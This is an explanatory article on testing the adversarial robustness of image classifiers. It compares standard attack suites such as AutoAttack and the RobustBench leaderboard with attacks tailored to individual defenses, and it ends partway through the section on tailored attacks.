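# Standard Attack Suites and Tailored Attacks: How to Test Whether an AI Model Is Robust

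## What does a robustness figure measure?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a list of classes. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can turn a classifier's correct answer into a wrong one. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, mention road signs that a self-driving car misreads and malicious programs that a malware detector classifies as harmless.

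Testers measure a model's robustness by attacking it and counting the inputs on which every attack fails. Some run a standard suite, a fixed set of attacks with fixed settings, on every model. Others study how a particular defense works, then design a tailored attack against it (an "adaptive attack" in the research literature). A defense is anything a designer adds to a model or its training to make it robust. The two kinds of test can give very different figures for the same model because each figure depends on the attacks used.

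### What the attacker may do

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give two definitions of an adversarial example in the slides for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The first, which they call correct but hard to formalize, covers any input crafted to fool a neural network. The second, which is easy to formalize but incomplete, covers only misclassified inputs within a set distance of a natural input. Most robustness figures rely on the second definition because testers can use it to count adversarial examples.

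The distance is one part of the threat model, the stated limits on what attackers may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. Without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. It is trivial if attackers have no limits, because they can then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

The most common limit for images is 8/255. Digital pictures usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The largest change to any single value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$, must not exceed $\varepsilon = 8/255$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) uses this limit for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger pictures of ImageNet. It takes both limits from earlier researchers,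 who chose them so that no allowed change should alter a picture's correct label.

Real attackers do not keep to the 8/255 limit. Someone who sticks tape on a road sign, for example, changes a few pixels by far more than that and leaves the rest alone. Carlini and colleagues concede that the limit matches real threats poorly and that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic ones. They defend the limit by arguing that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. If they are right, only a bad figure is informative well outside the laboratory.

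A threat model also specifies the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer. For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as benign.

A robustness figure also depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, sometimes just the top label rather than the probabilities, and may have a limited number of queries. The US standards institute, NIST, makes the same distinction in its attack taxonomy (2025). Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests because of Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that resists every white-box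 attack also resists every black-box attack, but the converse does not hold.

Limits on an attacker's computation are more contentious. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits, arguing that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. But anyone who tests a hundred models needs some limit, and Croce and colleagues aim for accuracy "within a reasonable computational budget".

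### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under every change the threat model allows. For test images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, a classifier $f$ and a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\,\}.$$

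Robustness is hard to measure because the model must be right for every allowed version of an image, whereas ordinary accuracy takes one run per image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, and under the 8/255 limit most of them can take 17 levels, which gives roughly $10^{3780}$ allowed versions of a single picture. Random sampling can miss rare failures that an attacker would find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately. Exact calculation is also infeasible for networks of useful size, since the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note.

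Testers therefore run attacks, which search for a change to an image that fools the model. If an attack finds one, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by feeding the altered picture to the model. If the attack fails, either no such change exists or the attack missed it, because it took too few steps or because some feature of the model misdirected the search. The result looks the same in both cases. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, meaning that it can be too high but never too low.

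Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. Attack A makes the model misclassify 300 of those 900, so its robust accuracy is at most 60%. Attack B succeeds on another 150 that A missed, which leaves 450 and lowers the bound to 45%. A third attack might lower it further.

The counting has to go image by image. Say B broke 350 images in all, 200 of which A had already broken. On its own, B leaves 550 images standing and A leaves 600, so a tester who reports the better of the two attacks will announce 55%. But the real attacker may choose whichever attack works on the image at hand, and only 450 images survive both. Athalye and colleagues put the rule as a formula. With $a(x)$ for the image that attack $a$ produces from $x$, and a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, testers should report

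$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ \text{score}(a(x)) \qquad\text{and not}\qquad \min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \text{score}(a(x)).$$

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. If it can be proved for 200 of the images that no allowed change alters the model's correct answer, then robust accuracy is at least 20%. This certified lower bound holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The true figure for the 1,000 images therefore lies between 20% and 45%. The remaining 250 images are undecided because no attack has broken them but no proof covers them.

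In practice this gap can be wide. According to Croce and colleagues, lower bounds often fall far below the true figure, especially when the designers did not train the model for certification. Most of the models that hold up best under attack come from adversarial training, in which the designer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answers to the altered images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still describes these models as hard to verify. For them, the upper bound is often the only informative number available, and how close it is to the true figure depends on the strength of the attack.

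### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks search with the gradient of the classifier's loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. A white-box attacker can compute this gradient with one backward pass through the network.

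The basic attack of this kind is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the center of both attack and training. It starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image $x$ and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

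Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, not its magnitude. The projection $\Pi_B$ moves any value that has left the allowed region $B$ back to the edge. Suppose a pixel's original value is 120, the limit is 8, the step size is 2 and, for simplicity, the attack starts at the original value. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, and the projection moves it back to 128.

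Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from around 100,000 random starting points and found that the loss has many peaks, which lie far apart but have very similar heights, so the result depended little on where the attack started. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher peaks could exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, a paper from December 2025, still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defenses.

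### Gradient masking and two remedies

The conjecture does not help a tester when the gradient is useless. Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. For example, a defense might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is also zero, so PGD stays at its starting point however many steps the tester runs, and the model appears robust. Yet an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 can push almost any of them across a rounding threshold, and the classifier is as easy to fool as it was without the rounding.

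Athalye and colleagues worked out a remedy for steps like this one that have no usable derivative. They named it Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real model forward, rounding included, and on the backward pass replaces the troublesome step $g$ with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. If $g$ changes the image only a little, so that $g(x)\approx x$, the replacement can be the identity function, and the gradient at an image $\hat{x}$ becomes

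$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each step then points in a slightly wrong direction, and the attack usually needs more steps. Keeping the original function in the forward pass matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became much weaker or failed.

They tried BPDA on thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros (with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000). The designers' own attack for these discrete inputs left the model with 50% accuracy at a limit of 0.031 (8/255), while BPDA left it with 0%. Another defense, PixelDefend, used a generative model to clean each image before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and dismissed an attack through the whole system as impractical. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%.

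Randomness masks gradients in another way. If a model transforms each input at random before classifying it, a gradient computed for one random draw may point in the wrong direction for the next. The standard remedy is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT: the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. For a classifier $f_r$ whose behavior depends on a random value $r$, and $K$ independent draws $r_1,\dots,r_K$ of that value,

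$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] \;\approx\; \frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x)+\dots+\nabla_x f_{r_K}(x)}{K}.$$

One defense randomly resized each picture and padded it with a random border. The designers' best attack, which averaged over a small fixed set of patterns, left accuracy at 32.8%, and they judged an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran Expectation over Transformation (EOT) over the full range of patterns and reduced accuracy to 0%. For another defense, which randomly switched off parts of the network, ten draws per step gave a good enough gradient.

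### How the dispute began

The argument about testing goes back to a run of such failures in 2017 and 2018. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten methods, from seven papers of the preceding year, for detecting adversarial examples rather than classifying them correctly. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first did not know that a detector existed, the second knew how the designers had trained it but had no copy of it, and the third knew its parameters.

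One detector caught 99% of adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested it against a stronger attack that still did not target the detector. The best version they could train caught 81% of the adversarial examples and raised a false alarm on 28% of natural images. When they aimed the attack at the classifier and detector together, it evaded both. Another detector looked for unusual statistical patterns in pictures of handwritten digits, and it worked against attacks that did not target it. It worked because the border pixels of those pictures are nearly always black and the attack brightened them. This difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared on CIFAR-10.

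The hardest of the ten detectors to defeat ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Their second attack averaged the loss over many random versions of the network, the same idea as EOT, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger, though still invisible, and they counted this detector as the only defense they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported the detector as much more effective than it was.

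A year later Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of nine defenses claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, each within the threat model its designers had stated. The two that were not broken were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, well below the accuracy originally reported for several of the broken defenses.

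These were small image classifiers whose scores are now of historical interest, but the testing problem remains. Many of the designers had run respectable attacks, but an attack that works well on existing models can fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness.

One response was to improve the fixed test. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public ranking that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that needs no manual tuning, so a model's score doesn't depend on how hard its developers tried to lower it. The other response was to design a new attack for each defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observed that the share of defenses whose designers had tried a tailored attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They found that these attempts were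 still inadequate, and concluded that the work can't be automated and that people must think through each defense individually. The two approaches overlap, since Croce and colleagues also publish the lower figure when a tailored attack pushes a model below its AutoAttack score.

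## How does AutoAttack work, and for which models is it reliable?

Before AutoAttack, Ling and colleagues (2019) tried to put every defense through the same test with DEEPSEC, a software platform that re-implemented many common attacks and defenses and ran them against each other. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that readers should disregard DEEPSEC's main results, except as a study of how attacks carry over from one model to another.

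One objection was that DEEPSEC scored a defense by its average performance over all the attacks. If a model classifies every image correctly under nine attacks and every image incorrectly under a tenth, its average accuracy is 90%, but its robust accuracy is 0%, because an attacker would use the tenth. On CIFAR-10, this scoring ranked a defense called NAT first, although earlier attacks had already shown it to be weaker than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. DEEPSEC also averaged over different threat models. Carlini pointed out that a score of 60% then means that an attacker who picks a type of limit at random, and then an attack at random, fails 60% of the time.

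DEEPSEC also computed its altered images on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones. Ling and colleagues called this a white-box test, although no attack used the defended model's parameters. The platform also contained errors. Its version of FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, succeeded on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same model. An attack called LLC appeared stronger than its multi-step version, ILLC, with a success rate of 39% compared with 16.3%. But DEEPSEC had computed the 39% from only 134 images and the 16.3% from 1,000, so LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163. A fixed suite repeats such mistakes on every model it tests.

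Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, to run the same way on every model and still find the worst case. They found that even designers who tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues often overestimated how robust their defenses were. They blamed badly chosen settings and reliance on PGD alone. AutoAttack therefore combines four attacks, with all settings fixed in advance: two improved versions of PGD, an attack called FAB, and a black-box attack called Square Attack.

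### A step size that adjusts itself

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and the result depends heavily on the size the tester picks. Croce and Hein also found that the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so a test with 1,000 iterations may be hardly stronger than one with 50. PGD has no way to detect this and adjust.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, sets the step length from its own progress. The only number left to choose is how many iterations to run, and AutoAttack uses 100. With $\eta^k$ for the step length at iteration $k$, and the other symbols as before, each iteration computes

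$$z^{k+1} = \Pi_B\big(x^k + \eta^k \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x^k} L)\big),$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_B\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big).$$

The top line is a PGD step. The bottom line mixes in a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the search while the steps are long.

APGD's steps start at a length of $2\varepsilon$. Under the 8/255 limit that is 16 color levels, enough to cross the whole allowed range in one move. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD decides whether to halve the step length at checkpoints on iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the length if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Between iterations 22 and 41, at least 15 of the 19 moves must raise the loss to avoid this halving. APGD also halves the length if it did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since, which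 keeps the search from cycling. After each halving, APGD restarts from the best image found so far. The attack therefore searches the allowed region broadly at first and later searches close to the best image.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest, with a mean accuracy of 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the strongest PGD version. Most of the models on which APGD did worse masked their gradients, and better step lengths can't make up for a useless gradient. On these models, an extreme fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ happened to work best.

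### A loss that ignores the scale of the outputs

Sometimes the loss itself makes the gradient useless. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. To get probabilities from the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, it computes $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

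Suppose a model has three classes with logits (5, 3, 1), and the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the weights in the gradient are about −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. These are large enough for an attack to use.

Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which class the model picks for any image, so the model has exactly the same adversarial examples as before. But the probabilities of the two wrong classes are now $e^{-200}$, about $10^{-87}$, and $e^{-400}$. The smallest positive number that single precision, the usual format for neural networks, can store is about $10^{-45}$. Both probabilities are therefore rounded to zero, the probability of the correct class becomes exactly 1, and all three weights become zero. PGD then stays where it started, and the model looks perfectly robust.

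To avoid this, Croce and Hein designed the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, loss. Write $w$ for the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$ for all the logits in order from highest to lowest. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

For the logits (5, 3, 1), the DLR loss is $(3-5)/(5-1) = -0.5$. For (500, 300, 100), it is $(300-500)/(500-100) = -0.5$, because the scale cancels. The scale also cancels in the gradient. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model's answer is correct and becomes positive when a wrong class overtakes the right one. A simpler loss, which subtracts the correct logit from the highest wrong one, would go from −2 to −200 under the same rescaling. In the 2020 tests, the simpler loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

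The rescaling problem also occurs in practice. One of the CIFAR-10 models in the study had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images, and APGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.67%. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero. APGD with the DLR loss lowered the same model's accuracy to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD also gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

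AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR. It picks the nine wrong classes with the highest logits and runs APGD toward each of them in turn. For a target class $t$, the loss is

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1-(s_3+s_4)/2}.$$

Outside MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the targeted version gave a lower accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons. On one model, it lowered accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. Untargeted DLR needs at least three logits and targeted DLR at least four, so neither works on a detector that only outputs "threat" or "no threat".

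### FAB and Square Attack

FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, whereas APGD accepts any change within the limit. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves the image toward that boundary while keeping the total change small. The attack succeeds if the final change is within the limit. FAB uses the gradients of the logits without converting the logits to probabilities, so the vanishing weights in the example above do not affect it. AutoAttack again targets nine classes, because the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which is practical for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but takes too much computation for the 1,000 of ImageNet.

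Square Attack needs only the model's output scores. It changes a randomly placed square patch of the picture, keeps the change if the scores move toward a wrong answer, and repeats this up to 5,000 times. When gradients are good, it is weaker than the gradient-based attacks. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 44.28% under APGD with targeted DLR. Square Attack is useful mainly for models whose gradients mislead the other three attacks.

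The four attacks run one after another, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as broken once any attack succeeds, because a single counterexample is enough to show that the model is not robust on it. For one model in the 2020 study, the four attacks run separately left accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%. Averaging these in the style of DEEPSEC would give 47%, and the best single attack gives 31.19%, but AutoAttack's image-by-image count gives 29.35%.

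AutoAttack's thoroughness takes extra computation. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) counts how many times each part must run the network forward or backward on an image that survives every attack. The table lists these counts beside each part's worst failure in the 2020 study, which Croce and Hein defined as the largest gap on any one model between that part's result and the best single attack's.

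| Part of AutoAttack | What it uses | Passes per surviving image | Worst failure, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | gradient of the loss | 200 | 89 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | gradient of the loss | 1,800 | under 12 |
| FAB, targeted | gradients of the logits | 2,727 | 59 |
| Square Attack | output scores only | 5,000 | 70 |

Different attacks fail on different models. In its worst result, APGD with cross-entropy left a model with 89.48% accuracy, while targeted DLR and FAB each reduced it to 0%. On another model, APGD with cross-entropy left 2.06%, almost the best result of any attack, but FAB left 58.13% and Square Attack 71.43%. A tester who used only APGD with cross-entropy, only FAB or only Square Attack would have certified at least one worthless defense. Targeted DLR was much more dependable, but on one model it left accuracy nearly 12 points above the lowest figure,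 and on all nine MNIST models Square Attack gave the lowest figure or tied for it.

### The 2020 results

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers at recent leading conferences. Of these, 49 models were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the designers had published for 48 of the 49. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the other model, the designers had reported 52.81% after running a variant of PGD from 180 starting points with 200 iterations each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that with far less computation. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test images, so sampling error could explain the smallest differences, but not a gap of 30 points.

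The corrections also changed the ranking of the models. They were moderate for ordinary adversarial training, where the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model fell from a published 47.04% to 44.04%. Adversarial interpolation, a variant that trains on altered images with altered labels, had a published robust accuracy of 68.7%, one of the highest for CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced this to 36.45%, below the model of Mądry and colleagues.

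The suite also did well on randomized defenses. Croce and Hein adapted it by averaging each APGD gradient over 20 random draws, using the EOT method of Athalye and colleagues. They left out FAB because it stops right at the decision boundary, where a little randomness can reverse the misclassification. In all nine tests, the accuracy was below the published figure, and in seven of them it was lower by more than 10 points.

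Even so, they wanted AutoAttack to become "the minimal test for any new defense" and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench and the models it leaves out

For the RobustBench ranking, the organizers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. They require a public paper and normally a copy of the trained model. They accept only classifiers on which they think a fixed suite of attacks is reliable, which excludes three kinds of model.

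Models whose gradients are mostly zero, such as those that round their inputs, are excluded because gradient attacks fail on them. BPDA often works on these models, but someone has to choose a suitable replacement function for each defense, and Croce and colleagues doubt that anyone can standardize this choice. They also knew of no competitive defense that relied only on zero gradients.

They also exclude randomized models, despite the good results of 2020. By then Tramèr and colleagues had shown that averaging over random draws is sometimes not enough. It is also unclear what it means for a model to be right on an image if it can answer "cat" on one run and "dog" on the next.

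The last models excluded are those that solve an optimization problem for each input before producing an output, as many test-time defenses do. Computing a gradient through that optimization is very difficult or takes a great deal of compute, and attackers usually need hand-designed losses.

Croce and colleagues admit that the exclusions may bias the ranking. They chose to rank fewer models reliably rather than include every model with unreliable figures, and promised to lift the restrictions if someone found a standard test that worked for the excluded models. RobustBench's project description still listed all three restrictions in 2026, with an exception for defenses that come with a proof.

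AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of some models even though they satisfy the rules. For these models, RobustBench relies on a suggestion from Carlini and colleagues that if a black-box attack does better than white-box attacks, something is probably wrong with the gradients. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below what the other three attacks achieved together, which means more than 20 additional images on a test set of 10,000. The organizers added the warning after the case of k-Winners-Take-All, a defense on which Square Attack lowered accuracy over 10 points further than the white-box attacks did, and further restarts lowered it even more. A model that triggers the warning needs a tailored attack.

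RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and, in a separate column, its best known accuracy, which is the lowest that AutoAttack or any outside evaluation has reached. It ranks the models by best known accuracy.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the reference benchmark, but researchers do not always run it as designed. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a fixed quarter of the test images, and its figures are about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard. Comparisons between models in that paper are still fair because they all went through the same reduced test, but the figures cannot be compared directly with those in other papers.

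AutoAttack is also poorly suited to comparing models without robustness training. In the tests for *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), it pushed nearly all of them below 10% accuracy, so the paper used a weaker attack that left measurable differences between them.

### How much do stronger automatic attacks add?

If AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples on the models it accepts, later attacks should find them. Several teams have built general-purpose attacks that need no tuning and tested them on mostly the same models.

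Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, looked at the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, a difference that an attacker wants to increase. Raising the wrong logit and lowering the correct one both help, but they can require moving the input in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a single input, currently 0, that the attacker can move anywhere between −2 and +2. Moving right lowers the correct logit steeply, but it also lowers the wrong logit, and the model's answer is still correct at +2. Moving left raises the wrong logit, slowly at first, and the attack would succeed at −2. PGD fails because it follows the combined gradient, which points right, even though that gradient is neither zero nor random.

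Their Margin Decomposition attack targets only one of the two logits for the first 20 steps, switching logits at each restart, and then targets the difference between them for 80 steps. They traced much of the imbalance to label smoothing, a technique that trains the model to be less certain of the correct class. Adding label smoothing to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under Margin Decomposition went from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the apparent gain in robustness was false.

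On some models, Margin Decomposition was much stronger than other single untargeted attacks, by up to 6.4 points. Ma and colleagues then combined their attacks into a suite and compared it with AutoAttack on 17 adversarially trained models. Their suite was better by about 0.07 points on average and 0.40 points at most, and it was slightly worse on two models. The gain was small because AutoAttack's nine target classes had already avoided most of the imbalance. The new suite is also a riskier choice for an unfamiliar model because it lacks Square Attack or any other attack that works without gradients.

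*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack designed mainly for speed. Although it is called adaptive, nobody tailors it to a defense by hand. It attacks all the images once from random starting points, records which starting directions succeeded against the model, and favors similar directions afterward. After each round it also drops a growing share of the images, those with the lowest loss, and spends the time on images that seem closer to being misclassified. On all 47 models tested, it produced a lower accuracy than AutoAttack with about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. The accuracy was lower by 0.1 points on average and by just under 0.5 at most.

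Melamed and colleagues' method, MALT, changes only the choice of target classes. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, but a class with a lower logit may be easier to reach if its logit rises quickly as the image changes. MALT therefore divides the gap between two logits by the size of the difference between their gradients, which is how fast the gap can close. A class that is 6 behind and can close the gap at a rate of 6 per unit of change is closer than one that is 2 behind and can close it at a rate of 1. For one ImageNet image on which AutoAttack had failed, the target class that worked ranked 52nd by logit.

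MALT scores the top 100 classes this way, picks nine, and runs APGD toward them. On nine models for CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet, it broke every image that AutoAttack broke and a few more. The models' accuracy was 0 to 0.07 points lower than under AutoAttack. MALT ran about 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100 and five times faster on ImageNet.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) introduced an attack that uses differences between probabilities instead of between logits and outperforms earlier single attacks. The paper also extends testing to a million images, up from the usual 10,000 or fewer.

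For adversarially trained models, years of work on automatic attacks have changed measured robust accuracy by tenths of a percentage point or less. This is good evidence that AutoAttack comes close to the limit of what such attacks can find. It is weaker evidence that the measured accuracy is close to the true robust accuracy, because nearly all these attacks follow gradients of similar losses and could miss the same adversarial examples.

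For a few models, AutoAttack's results can be checked against mathematical proofs. The most robust MNIST model in the 2020 study had a certified lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a small network with a certified lower bound of 32.24% has an AutoAttack figure of 32.64%. In both cases AutoAttack was at most 0.64 points above the true value. But these networks were trained to make proofs possible, and the CIFAR-10 network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. AutoAttack may be less accurate for the large adversarially trained networks at the top of the ranking, for which nobody has comparable proofs.

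### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for the 8/255 limit had 99 entries. The top model, a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, had 93.68% accuracy without an attack and 73.71% under attack. The best model for this limit in the 2020 study had 59.53% accuracy under attack.

For 83 of the 99 entries, the AutoAttack figure and the best known figure are identical. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the best known column contains only results that someone has reported to the ranking or that the organizers have added. For example, a model trained with feature scattering has 36.64% in both columns, although Ma and colleagues had lowered it to 36.25% and Liu and colleagues to 36.31%. Omissions of this kind are small. Among the 16 entries where the columns differ, the gap is at most 0.13 points for 11 and 0.37 for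 another.

The other four entries have gaps of 2 to 11 points. k-Winners-Take-All scores 18.50% under AutoAttack, but its robust accuracy is 7.40% at best. The remaining three each add a component to an adversarially trained model that was already on the leaderboard. The component is either MeanSparse, an operation inserted after training that thins out the network's internal signals, or a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking contains another MeanSparse model. The table compares these four extended models with the originals, using the best known figure for each original.

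| Added component | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known | Marked as potentially unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, larger network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | no |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | no |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | yes |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% | no |

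Each of the four additions made its original model less robust under the best known attack, although AutoAttack measured improvements of between 1 and 5 points. Simple attacks exposed this. For MeanSparse, the evaluators reran the two APGD attacks with BPDA. For the neural ODE block, they computed altered images on the original model and fed them to the new one. A MeanSparse model would lead both rankings if they were based on AutoAttack's figures alone.

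All four models technically satisfy RobustBench's rules and contain a well-tested, adversarially trained network. AutoAttack is accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point on that network alone, but it is off by several points once someone adds a component that interferes with the gradients. The warning appeared for the model with the neural ODE block but for none of the three MeanSparse models. It appears only if Square Attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, and random search may be too weak to find them on a model this robust.

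## How is an attack tailored to one defense?

To tailor an attack to a defense, an attacker has to work out why earlier attacks on it failed. Tramèr and colleagues did this for 13 defenses and described the whole process, including their wrong guesses and failed attempts. Earlier papers of this kind usually presented only the final attack, which Tramèr and colleagues suspected was one reason designers kept testing their own defenses badly.

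They chose defenses that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and that each illustrated a different idea. If two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they included only one. They reported a result for every defense on their original list, so they didn't leave out any that held up. The sample still isn't random, so the failure of all 13 defenses doesn't give a failure rate for published defenses in general. But they didn't choose only easy targets, and they expected at least one defense to withstand their attacks.

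### From the code to a new attack

For each defense, Tramèr and colleagues first read the paper for odd results and for gaps in the designers' own tests. Then they read the code, which was available for all 13 defenses, and ran simple attacks to check their guesses. Next they wrote a loss that should rise as the attack gets closer to success, chose a method for maximizing it, and looked at where the attack failed. They used each failure to form a new guess and repeated the process.

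One of the 13 defenses is a detector that accepts an image only if it passes two checks. The model's answer must be stable under random noise, and a few steps of PGD must be enough to change that answer. In one of the designers' tests, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with a loss based on the gap between logits. These two losses normally give results within a few points of each other, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in the code. They found that the designers' version of PGD left out the sign function, so its steps shrank to almost nothing whenever the model was confident.

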